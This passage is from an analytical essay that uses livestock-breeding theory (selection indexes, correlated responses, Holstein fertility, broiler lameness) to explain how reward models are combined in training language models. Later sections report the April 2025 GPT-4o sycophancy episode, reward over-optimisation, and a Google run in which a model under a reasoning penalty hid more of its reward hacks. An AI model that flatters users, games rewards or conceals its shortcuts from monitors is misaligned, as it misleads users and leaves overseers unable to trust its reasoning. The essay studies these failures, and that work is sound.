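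Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, relaxed the assumptions. He measured a trait's importance as its economic weight times its heritability times its standard deviation. When one of two uncorrelated traits is twice as important as the other, the index gains only 12% more than tandem selection, and when it is three times as important, 5% more. In the yield and fertility example the ratio is six to one, and the index gains half a percent more than selecting on yield alone. An index is most useful when the traits are about equally important and negatively correlated. With equally important traits and a phenotypic correlation of −0.5, it gains twice as much as tandem selection. It gains 43% more than selection by minimum standards if the breeder keeps half the animals, and 22% more if the breeder keeps a tenth.

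Young found no case in which the index gained less than minimum standards did, but he still thought a breeder might prefer standards because they are simpler to apply. Their disadvantage is also smaller when selection is strict. With two equally important, uncorrelated traits, it falls from 18% when the breeder keeps half the animals to 9% when the breeder keeps a twentieth. Standards can also save money on measurement, since a breeder who rejects animals on a trait that is cheap to measure need not measure an expensive one on them.

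The more fundamental reason to prefer minimum standards is that an index assumes each unit of improvement in a trait is worth the same. Van der Werf notes that this may be false, and that breeders may then have grounds for using standards. A pig that cannot walk is worth little however fast it grows, but in a weighted sum enough growth makes up for bad legs. Young's comparison doesn't cover such cases because he measured every method by its gain in a weighted sum. He also assumed straight-line relationships throughout.

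Well-chosen standards are stricter on more important traits. When one trait is twice as important as the other and the breeder keeps 10% of the animals, Young's best standards keep the top 14% on the more important trait and the top 71% on the other. When it is three times as important, they keep the top 11% and the top 91%, so the standard for the less important trait removes only the worst 9%.

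### Holding a trait still or setting a target

Sometimes a breeder cares more about keeping a trait at its current level than about its economic value. In 1959 Kempthorne and Nordskog published the restricted selection index, which maximises gain in the breeding goal while leaving chosen traits unchanged. A trait stays level when the index has no covariance with the trait's breeding value, so the breeder adds that condition and solves for the best weights that satisfy it. In the example, fertility stays level if −0.049b₁ + 0.05b₂ = 0, which makes b₂ equal to 0.98b₁. This condition alone determines the ratio of the weights when the index has only two traits, but leaves room to optimise when it has more.

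Minimum standards can also keep a trait constant. Young discusses Merino sheep in which selection on an index for fleece weight and crimp, the waviness of the wool, would have gradually reduced crimp. He points out that the breeder could keep crimp constant with either a specially built index or a suitable pair of standards.

In 1969, Pesek and Baker proposed the desired-gains index, for which the breeder specifies the proportions in which the traits should change. Since selection changes the traits in proportion to Gb, the breeder sets Gb equal to the desired changes, d, and solves for the index weights, b = G⁻¹d, without needing goal weights. If the breeder in the example asks for equal progress in yield and fertility, each trait rises by only 0.036 per round at an intensity of 1. Yield then improves about an eighth as much as it did under equal goal weights, and the request implies valuing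 fertility about 5.3 times as highly as yield. Van der Werf advises breeders to work out these implied weights, because a target that sounds moderate can require extreme ones.

A breeder who uses the wrong matrix here may not get the intended gains. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* describes a Pesek–Baker index that uses phenotypic correlations in place of G. If the breeder in the example used that index and asked for equal progress, the index weights would be equal, but yield would rise by 0.19 and fertility by less than 0.001.

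*Different goals, common ground* (Berry, Miglior and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 national dairy breeding programmes, counting Denmark, Finland and Sweden as one. Eight set their weights only from economic values, six only from desired gains, and seven mixed the two. Economic weights are easier to defend if the prices and costs behind them are sound. Desired gains are easier to explain and give more control over traits with little market value, such as health and welfare. However, they are based on preferences and depend on accurate genetic correlations.

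Restrictions also slow progress. Miyumo, Wasike and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken*, modelled breeding programmes for Kenyan chickens that set target gains for production traits while holding traits such as fertility constant. Reaching the targets took 5.5 to 8.5 generations, depending on whether the programme was for meat, eggs or both. Adding targets for feed efficiency or antibody response took longer. Leaving those two traits out was the most profitable choice in the model, but it made both worse.

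### The cost of wrong weights and wrong correlations

Moderate errors in the goal weights usually reduce the overall gain only slightly. If fertility deserves a weight of 1 in the example and the breeder uses 2, the loss is about 3% of the possible gain in H. The result was similar when Berry and colleagues compared the rankings of bulls under different national indexes. For the eight countries with economic weights, the milk-production parts of the indexes had an average correlation of 0.76. The average rose to 0.92 when the researchers applied each country's weights to the same Irish estimates of breeding value, so most of the disagreement had come from the estimates rather than the weights.

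The balance between traits is more sensitive to the weights, especially when the traits conflict. Raising the goal weight on fertility from 3.5 to 5 cuts progress in yield by more than two thirds. Van der Werf describes a similar problem with Merino wool, where realistic price changes can shift the best policy from producing more wool of the same thickness to producing the same weight of finer wool.

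A trait's weight in the index is also a poor guide to how much the trait will change. *How economic weights translate into genetic and phenotypic progress, and vice versa* (Simianer, Heise and colleagues, 2023) examines the index that German Holstein breeders used until 2021. Milk had 45% of the weight but accounted for only about 28% of the genetic progress, measured in genetic standard deviations. The mother's ease of calving had 3% of the weight and 8% of the progress. The researchers had expected roughly this pattern from index theory, which accounts for how reliably breeders can estimate each trait and how the traits correlate.

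They also calculated that if breeders slightly raised the weight on one group of traits, on average only about half of the resulting change would be in that group. For milk the figure was 21%, and the rest of the change was slower progress in all five other groups. When the breeders introduced a new index in 2021, they cut the weight on fertility from 10% to 7%. Expected progress in fertility still increased, probably because the index gave 18% of its weight to health, which has a genetic correlation of 0.41 with fertility.

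Simianer and colleagues then worked backwards from the observed progress to the weights that would have produced it. The implied weight on fertility was 75% higher than the official one, the weight on longevity was 30% lower, and the weight on maternal calving ease was negative. Breeders could also see each bull's separate estimates, so they may have been following their own preferences, but natural selection and errors in the assumed correlations could also have contributed. The calculation doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

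Errors in the correlations can do more harm than errors in the weights, and a breeder who monitors only total merit may not notice the harm. Suppose the breeder in the example values both traits equally but wrongly believes that the genetic correlation is zero. The resulting index loses only 1.2% of the possible gain in H, but fertility falls by 0.036 per round instead of rising by 0.013 as the breeder expects.

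Larger errors in the assumed correlations can make estimates less accurate when a helper trait is added. Van der Werf describes a trait with a heritability of 0.1 and a helper trait with a heritability of 0.5, where the genetic correlation is 0.5 and the correlation between the non-genetic influences is −0.5. With the correct correlations, including the helper trait makes the estimated breeding values 25% more accurate. If the breeder instead assumes a genetic correlation of −0.2 and a non-genetic correlation of 0.2, the estimates are 36% less accurate than if the breeder had ignored the helper trait.

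When breeders estimate many correlations from limited data, the estimates may not all be possible at once. For example, if one trait has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.28 with each other, but separate estimates could easily give −0.2. A matrix with such values implies that some combination of traits has a negative genetic variance, and an index built from it may put large weights on that combination.

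In 1981 J. F. Hayes and W. G. Hill proposed a remedy called bending. The eigenvalues of P⁻¹G are the heritabilities of particular combinations of traits, including the most and least heritable ones. Sampling error tends to make the highest eigenvalues too high and the lowest too low, sometimes below zero. Bending pulls them all towards their average, λ̄, by replacing G with

(1 − w)G + wλ̄P

where w is between 0 and 1. Gunawan and James (1986), in *The use of 'bending' in multiple trait selection*, used the technique on estimates for body weight and wool in crossbred sheep. The phenotypic estimates were generally consistent with one another, and the trouble lay in the genetic ones.

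If w reaches 1, the breeder is assuming that every trait has the same heritability and that the genetic correlations equal the phenotypic ones. The index formula then gives b = λ̄a, so the best index weights are proportional to the goal weights. A breeder who knows nothing about the genetics can therefore reasonably add up raw measurements, weighted by how much each trait matters. This method did poorly in the yield and fertility example because the heritabilities differed by a factor of six. Correcting for the heritabilities alone, with weights of 0.30 and 0.05, would have achieved 99.8% of the possible gain.

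### Residual traits

Breeders can also deal with a correlated trait by subtracting its influence before selecting. Large, fast-growing animals eat more, so a breeder who selected for low feed intake would tend to get small, slow-growing ones. Residual feed intake is the difference between what an animal eats and the intake predicted from its size and growth. Breeders usually predict intake by regressing measured intake on measured production, which leaves a residual with no phenotypic correlation with production. Developers do something similar if they adjust a reward model's scores to remove their correlation with answer length.

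This adjustment can leave the genetic correlation in place. In the yield and fertility example, the regression of measured yield on measured fertility has a slope of −0.1, so the residual is yield + 0.1 × fertility. This residual has zero correlation with measured fertility across the herd, but selecting on it at an intensity of 1 still lowers fertility by 0.044 per round, only about a tenth less than the 0.049 from selecting on yield alone.

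The phenotypic slope is too shallow because it mixes genetic and non-genetic influences. The slope between the breeding values is −0.049/0.05 = −0.98. Adjusting yield with this slope instead gives yield + 0.98 × fertility, the same as the restricted index that held fertility constant. The phenotypic adjustment works only when the two slopes are equal.

Kennedy and colleagues pointed out the problem with residual feed intake in 1993 and proposed a version that uses the genetic slopes. Mebratie, Madsen and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic parameters for body weight and different definitions of residual feed intake*, compared this version with the original using records on 56,649 broiler chickens. At the younger of two ages, they could not distinguish the genetic correlation between the two versions from 1, so either would have worked. At the older age, six days later, the correlation was clearly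 below 1. A drawback of the genetic version is that it may still correlate with the animals' measured production.

In pigs, the choice of feed-efficiency measure affected other traits. Shirali, Varley and Jensen (2018), in *Bayesian estimation of direct and correlated responses to selection*, calculated how much the best animals by each measure differed from the whole population. Selecting against the genetic residual lowered feed intake by 0.15 kg a day and left growth and leanness unchanged. Selecting against the phenotypic residual, or against the ratio of feed to weight gain, changed production unexpectedly. Selection on a ratio is especially hard to control because the ratio can improve through either of its parts, in this case lower feed intake or faster weight gain.

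Breeders have recently applied the genetic version to methane. Nguyen, Martínez-Álvaro and colleagues (2026), in *Optimisation of selection for methane mitigation by integrating production traits*, estimated that keeping the 10% of beef cattle with the lowest measured emissions would cut methane by 17% per generation. Combining data on gut microbes with production records made selection more accurate and raised the predicted cut to 23%, but also reduced daily weight gain by 14%. Selecting on methane adjusted for the breeding values of the production traits would cut methane by 15% without the loss of growth. These forecasts rely on estimated correlations, with methane records on only 287 animals, and the adjustment will protect growth only to the extent that those correlations are correct.

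## Combining reward models in the filter

Developers who score answers on several qualities have to combine the scores to decide which answers to keep. Most of their methods have a counterpart in breeding. In the table, r₁ and r₂ are scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, and s₁ to s_J are scores for a single quality from J different judges. A judge can be a reward model or a language model prompted to grade answers.

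| Method | Formula | Breeding counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ | Selection index |
| Pass thresholds | Keep if r₁ ≥ t₁ and r₂ ≥ t₂ | Minimum standards |
| One reward after another | r₁ for some rounds, then r₂ | Tandem selection |
| Constraint | Maximise average r₁ while average r₂ ≥ c | Restricted index |
| Ensemble mean | (s₁ + … + s_J)/J | Average of repeated measurements |
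| Ensemble minimum | min(s₁, …, s_J) | Worst of repeated measurements |

Training for one reward after another can undo earlier progress. In the yield and fertility example, a round of selection on yield alone, at an intensity of 1, raises yield by 0.30 and lowers fertility by 0.049. A round on fertility alone raises fertility by 0.05 and lowers yield by 0.049. A breeder who alternates gains 0.25 in yield over two rounds with fertility almost unchanged, compared with 0.38 using the restricted index. GLM-5's training ended with a distillation stage meant to counter a similar loss of skills.

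To apply a constraint, a developer can train on r₁ + λr₂ and raise λ whenever the average of r₂ falls below c. A breeder using a restricted index must calculate the weights in advance from estimated genetic correlations. The developer can find λ by trial, though in reward filtering each trial takes a round of training. The usual penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence is a much broader restriction, because it discourages change in every trait, including those nobody measures.

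### Putting rewards on a common scale

In a weighted sum, a reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation among the candidates. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the correlation between the total and the first reward is

w₁σ₁ / √(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²)

If two rewards have equal weights but the second has three times the standard deviation of the first, their total correlates at 0.32 with the first and 0.95 with the second. Keeping the best of 16 answers then raises the first reward by 0.56 of its standard deviations and the second by 1.68. If the developer divides each reward by its standard deviation before adding, both rise by 1.25 standard deviations. A reward's average level doesn't affect selection, so if every answer in the pool has a safety score of 0.9, safety has no effect on which answers the filter keeps.

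*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and three rewards. Two of the rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and the third has a standard deviation about nine times that of either. The third reward's variance makes up 91.1% of the variance of the total. It follows from their numbers that the total correlates at 0.98 with the third reward and only 0.31 with each of the others, so a filter that used this total would select almost entirely on the third reward.

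Most recent experiments on scaling use GRPO, an online RL algorithm that subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the rewards before this step loses information. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same update as totals of 0 and 2. The paper's method, also called GDPO, standardises each reward separately and then adds the results, which doubles the update in the second case. This problem does not affect a filter, which would keep the better answer in both cases.

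Standardising each reward separately can also change the order of the answers, and so which ones the filter keeps. Suppose one answer out of 16 is correct but long, and eight are short but wrong. All nine have a raw total of 1. After standardisation, being correct is worth about 4.1 and being short is worth 2, so the filter keeps the correct answer. But standardising gives more weight to whichever success is rarer. If eight answers were correct but long and one was short but wrong, the filter would keep the wrong one. Standardising can also magnify noise, because a reward that barely varies in the pool gets as much influence as one that separates good answers from bad.

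Liu and colleagues tested GDPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. The reward ranged from −3 to 3 for correctness and was 0 or 1 for format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and produced the right format in 80.7% of answers, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A version of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation never learned the format. The difference in reward ranges can't fully explain that failure, since ordinary GRPO added the same raw rewards and learned the format fairly well.

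Hu and colleagues change only the number by which GRPO divides the total. This changes how strongly each prompt affects training but not how its answers rank, so it would make no difference to a filter that keeps the best answer to each prompt. The change did help in RL, where a 7-billion-parameter model trained with seven rewards for writing code solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. On the benchmark from the same source as the training problems, its code passed all the tests more often than the GRPO model's but also crashed more often.

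A format reward may dominate the total while answers still differ in format, but once every answer has the right format, it adds the same amount to each total and no longer affects the choice. Developers sometimes still blame an easy reward for outweighing the others after the model has mastered it. For example, *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026), which also standardises rewards separately, argues that a format reward can quickly reach its maximum and then dominate the total.

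### Thresholds and conditional rewards

Llama 2 is an early example of using a threshold to combine reward models. Its developers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflicted, then combined the scores for the PPO stage of the later versions. An answer received its safety score if they had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe answers, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. On a test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Many unsafe answers to untagged prompts were therefore rewarded only for helpfulness.

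This gate is less strict than a breeder's minimum standard, because an answer that fails still receives a score. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 fails but gets a reward of 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 passes and gets 0.05. The developers rescaled the rewards after choosing between the two scores, so the rescaling could not correct for any difference between the two reward models' scales. In a filter, the developer can avoid this problem by discarding answers that fail.

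The gate also left information unused. On pairs of answers from the safety data, the safety model agreed with human annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On the helpfulness data, the safety model agreed 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Since the helpfulness model was almost as accurate as the safety model on the safety data, an index that used both scores to estimate each quality might have been more accurate than either score alone.

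A developer can also combine a threshold with a sum by making an easy reward conditional on a hard one. Liu and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model. They rewarded it for solving mathematical problems and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). When they simply added the two rewards, a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one. In the conditional version, only correct answers could earn the length reward. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

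| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary reward, the model's answers became shorter and less accurate under both algorithms. The conditional reward raised accuracy under both but led to more long answers. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a three-point difference is about one problem. On the other four mathematical benchmarks, GDPO with the conditional reward was the most accurate on two and within half a point of the best on the other two.

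Liu and colleagues also reduced the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers were too long, and AIME scores rose clearly only at 0.25. Similarly, doubling the weight on fertility in the yield and fertility example did not stop fertility from falling. In a smaller model trained on both rewards, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while accuracy dropped. With the conditional reward, each cut in the weight on length led to more answers over the limit, as the developer would expect.

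### Several judges of one quality

An ensemble is a group of judges that all score the same quality. Averaging their scores, like averaging several records of one cow's milk yield, does not remove an error that affects all of them. *Heritability and Repeatability*, a textbook chapter, explains that repeated records of one animal are correlated partly because of permanent environmental effects. For example, an early injury might lower every later record. Judges trained on similar data can likewise all make the same mistake about an answer.

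Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this matters. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error of the mean has variance

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

J judges with correlation ρ between them are equivalent to only J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one test on real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8.

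Disagreement among the judges is a poor way to detect mistakes they share. If every judge gives a confident wrong answer two extra points, the judges agree and their average is two points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the judges' scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the answer were two points better. The developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as an exact check of the answer.

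The outside measure can have errors too, and if there is only one, its errors look just like mistakes shared by all the judges. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, because only the judges' own mistakes would show up against both. Breeders use a similar idea when they estimate genetic effects from relatives raised in separate environments. But independent measures are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab used two judges from different model families as outside measures, their scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

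The mean is not the only way to combine judges. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) discusses three common rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It shows that they are approximations or limits of one expression. A standard formula from robust optimisation behaves in this way:

−τ log[(e^(−s₁/τ) + … + e^(−s_J/τ)) / J]

When τ is very large, the formula gives the mean. As τ falls, it subtracts a growing penalty for disagreement, and as τ approaches zero, it gives the minimum. A developer who uses the minimum is in effect applying a breeder's minimum standards to the judges' scores, because an answer's lowest score exceeds a threshold only if every judge's score does.

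These rules made little difference when Afrin and Shihab compared them. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and the other rules, including using the best single judge, gave one for between 7.5% and 10.8%. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every rule failed on most of the problems where it could have succeeded. Using five judges instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all the judges, and reduced how much the winning score overstated quality. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct on average, so a stronger model might give different results.

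### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

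The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so OpenAI thinks it probably added to the problem.

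A breeder would recognise this as a change in index weights. Adding a new reward reduces the old reward's influence, even if the old reward keeps the same nominal weight. If the two rewards have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the correlation between the total and the old reward drops from 1 to 0.71. The direction of change in an unmeasured trait can then reverse. In an invented example, the old rewards lower sycophancy by 0.10 per round, and each of three changes raises it by 0.04. Sycophancy still falls by 0.06 per round with any one change, but rises by 0.02 with all three. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this reversal, even though their effects are additive.

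OpenAI's tests before the release also shared a weakness with the new reward. Automated evaluations generally looked good and a small group of users liked the new model, but users' preferences were likely to have the same bias towards agreeable answers as their thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and in hindsight their judgment was more independent of the reward. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' positive response.

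This account does not establish which change caused the problem. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". The account includes no reward weights, no before-and-after measurements of sycophancy, and no results from retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal. The index interpretation fits some changes better than others. Memory, for instance, may affect how a model treats a particular user without changing the reward. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

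### Selecting on an indicator

Breeders often select on an indicator, a trait that is easier to measure than the one they care about. Dairy breeders, for example, select against high white-cell counts in milk because a high count usually means an udder infection. The response in the trait they care about is

R = i × h × r_G × σ_A

where i and h refer to the indicator, σ_A refers to the desired trait, and r_G is the genetic correlation between the two. The indicator can therefore respond strongly while the desired trait hardly changes. White cells also fight infection, so in principle selection could lower the count partly by weakening a cow's defences.

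In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The model's written reasoning about hacking is an indicator of whether it hacks. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking increased by 26%. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

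With the penalty in place, the model mentioned hacking less often in its reasoning, but its use of shortcuts rose by 26%. A model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. The published figures do not show whether shortcuts also increased in the comparison run, so something other than the penalty may have caused the 26% rise.

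### How the scorer loses accuracy

The breeder's equation treats accuracy as a constant for each round. If it stayed constant, stricter filtering would always help. In practice, quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO. They began each round by training a new reward model on new comparisons between the latest model's answers. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the trained model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original exceeded about 200 nats. In later rounds, the gold score stayed positive at similar divergences, and the gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed. Most of the methods they tested gained little after the third round.

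Filtering should reach such distances much more slowly. If a model reproduced the kept answers exactly and the scorer never changed, k rounds of best-of-n filtering would equal one round of best-of-nᵏ. Five rounds with 16 answers per prompt would be equivalent to choosing the best of about a million, a distance of only about 13 nats. The comparison is rough, because PPO may move a model a long way without improving its score, but it suggests that a few rounds of filtering put much less pressure on a reward model than a long PPO run does.

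A reward model loses some accuracy under filtering even if the model being trained never exploits it. If its accuracy is 0.5 across a normally distributed pool, its accuracy among the top 10% by score is only about 0.23, because those answers differ less. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons when they thought one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. As filtering makes answers more alike, more comparisons will be close.

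Reward models also become less reliable when answers no longer resemble the ones they were trained on, so Llama 2's developers collected new human comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round of tuning. Models that predict breeding values from DNA markers similarly become less accurate over generations as the links between markers and genes change, so breeders retrain them on records from recent animals.

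The breeding analogy is weakest where the scorer's mistakes can be inherited. A breeder who mistakes a cow's luck for merit makes less progress, but the cow's calves don't inherit the luck. A reward model's error often depends on something in the answer, such as a confident tone. Fine-tuning can teach the next model to use that tone, and the reward model will then make the same mistake again, so the error can accumulate over rounds.

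Breeders have a milder form of this problem when they select on an indicator of the trait they want. Selecting lambs by live weight could favour large guts as well as more meat, and the offspring would inherit the large guts too. But a scale responds only to weight, and a flock has a limited number of inherited ways to be heavy. A language model can vary its wording almost without limit, and a reward model may respond to many features unrelated to quality. Results from breeding therefore probably understate how quickly a scorer can lose accuracy in model training.

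Wolf and colleagues found that training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest round's. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds did no better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million, taking either the mean or the minimum of the scores came close to pooling the data. These models were tiny by current standards, and the gold model only approximated human judgement.

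The original model was the most reliable starting point for each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model, it did not recover from early over-optimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. EvolveSearch also restarted from its base model in each round, so any flaws from earlier rounds could carry over only through the data.

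## Unselected traits that changed in livestock and crops

Selecting on an error-free score can still cause unwanted changes, because animals do not inherit their traits separately. A correlated response is a change in one trait caused by selection on another. Breeders have tracked some of these changes for decades, occasionally with an unselected line for comparison. Their records show how large the changes can become and how far later selection has reversed them.

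### How selection on one trait moves another

Suppose a breeder selects on trait X and ignores trait Y. The expected change in Y after one round is

CR_Y = i × h_X × h_Y × r_G × σ_Y

Here i is the selection intensity on X, h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r_G is the genetic correlation, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y as measured. Since h_Y × σ_Y is the standard deviation of breeding values for Y, this is the same formula as for selecting on an indicator, except that the breeder is not trying to change Y.

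*Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) gives real estimates for US Holstein cows. They are close to the invented ones in the earlier yield and fertility example. Milk yield has a heritability of 0.30. Daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's eligible daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day period, has a heritability of 0.04. Their genetic correlation is −0.35. Selecting on milk alone at an intensity of 1 raises yield by 0.30 standard deviations and lowers pregnancy rate by 0.038 standard deviations. That drop is too small for a farmer to see among the ordinary differences between cows, but it recurs in every generation.

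Measured in standard deviations of breeding values, yield rises by 0.55 per round and fertility falls by 0.19, about a third as fast. Fertility's low heritability makes it look safe from selection partly because of the units used.

A genetic correlation can arise because one gene affects both traits, which is called pleiotropy. It can also arise from linkage disequilibrium, in which offspring tend to inherit particular variants of separate genes together, usually because the genes lie close to each other on a chromosome. When an animal produces eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments. This exchange, called recombination, gradually separates the variants of neighbouring genes, but it cannot separate the two effects of a single gene. If two genes recombine 10% of the time, the association between their variants halves in about seven generations. If they recombine 1% of the time,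 halving takes about 69 generations, which is centuries in cattle.

*Pleiotropy or linkage?* (Chebib and Guillaume, 2021) compared these two causes of genetic correlation in simulated populations. Some populations had 120 genes that each affected two traits, and others had 120 pairs of neighbouring genes, with each gene in a pair affecting one trait. Natural selection favoured certain combinations of the traits. Unless mutations were very frequent, the paired genes maintained a clearly lower genetic correlation, even if they never recombined, because a mutation in a pair usually changes only one trait. The two causes are hard to tell apart in real animals because DNA markers often identify a wide stretch of chromosome rather than a single gene.

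Clones do not recombine, so trait correlations caused by linkage persist in a clonal population, as do those caused by pleiotropy. *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, a study of water fleas, tests which cause is responsible by comparing populations that differ in how often they reproduce sexually. Correlated responses should differ between these populations if linkage causes the correlation, but not if pleiotropy does.

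### Milk yield and fertility in Holstein cows

Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of US Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg, and the time the cows took to conceive rose by about 30 days. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the University of Minnesota kept one line of Holsteins unselected from 1964 onwards as a control, selected another for milk, and managed both in the same way. Yield and fertility followed the national trends in the selected line but did not change in the unselected line.

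The correlated-response formula gives a figure close to the actual decline. VanRaden and Seykora's estimates imply about five extra days to conceive for every 1,000 kg of genetic gain in milk, or 26 days for the whole rise in yield. The estimates date from after most of the decline, so this is a consistency check rather than a true forecast. The calculation also treats the whole rise as genetic, whereas Hill attributes part of the national increase to the environment.

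Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of unselected and modern Holsteins. About 41% of the 45,878 markers they examined had changed in frequency by at least ten percentage points. Across the genome, the markers' estimated effects on milk yield and pregnancy rate had a correlation of −0.27, so variants that increased milk tended to reduce fertility. Among regions that selection had altered, the correlation was −0.30 in those with known fertility genes and −0.21 in those without. They concluded that selection for milk variants had carried along harmful variants of nearby fertility genes, and that some genes affected both traits. The difference between −0.30 and −0.21 fits that conclusion, but a marker's estimated effect reflects every gene near it, so the comparison cannot show how much each cause contributed.

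According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, breeders believed that better management would make up for any genetic decline in fertility, but it did not.

The official US selection index for dairy cattle changed slowly. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025) traces it back to 1971, when milk and fat had all the weight. In 1994, the index added how long a cow stays in the herd, with a weight of 20%. In 2003, it added pregnancy rate with a weight of 7%, which rose to 11% in 2010.

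VanRaden and Seykora found that the genetic decline in fertility had stopped by 1995, eight years before the index included pregnancy rate. They credit the new weight on longevity and an adjustment of milk records for the time a cow had previously taken to conceive. Longevity has a genetic correlation of 0.59 with pregnancy rate, so selecting for longevity produced a favourable correlated response in fertility that helped to stop the unfavourable one. The environmental trend in fertility was still downward in 2003, which may be why Ma and colleagues describe an almost straight decline until 2004.

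Fertility has partly recovered since then. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that actual pregnancy rates have risen faster than breeding values since 2000, so management must have contributed as well as selection. The Nordic countries acted earlier and have included fertility in their index since 1994. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports an upward genetic trend there. By 2025 the US index gave only 3% of its weight to pregnancy rate and another 3% to two measures of conception. USDA expects a decade of selection on this index to raise both conception rates by a little over two percentage points and leave pregnancy rate almost unchanged.

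### Legs, hearts and appetite in broiler chickens

Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, have changed even more than dairy cows. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cites a comparison of 42-day-old birds in which a commercial type from 2001 weighed 2.67 kg and a line preserved from 1957 weighed 0.54 kg.

Leg problems are the best-known harmful side effect of breeding broiler chickens. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008), trained vets scored how well about 51,000 birds in 176 British flocks could walk, a few days before slaughter. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, even though the farms had been culling lame birds. Husbandry clearly mattered too. On the vets' first visits, 8.5% of one company's birds walked poorly, compared with 23% to 30% at the other four companies.

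*Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) reviews several experiments in which researchers kept different types of bird in the same conditions. In one, 27% to 39% of birds from three fast-growing types were obviously lame, compared with 10% from a type that grew about a quarter more slowly.

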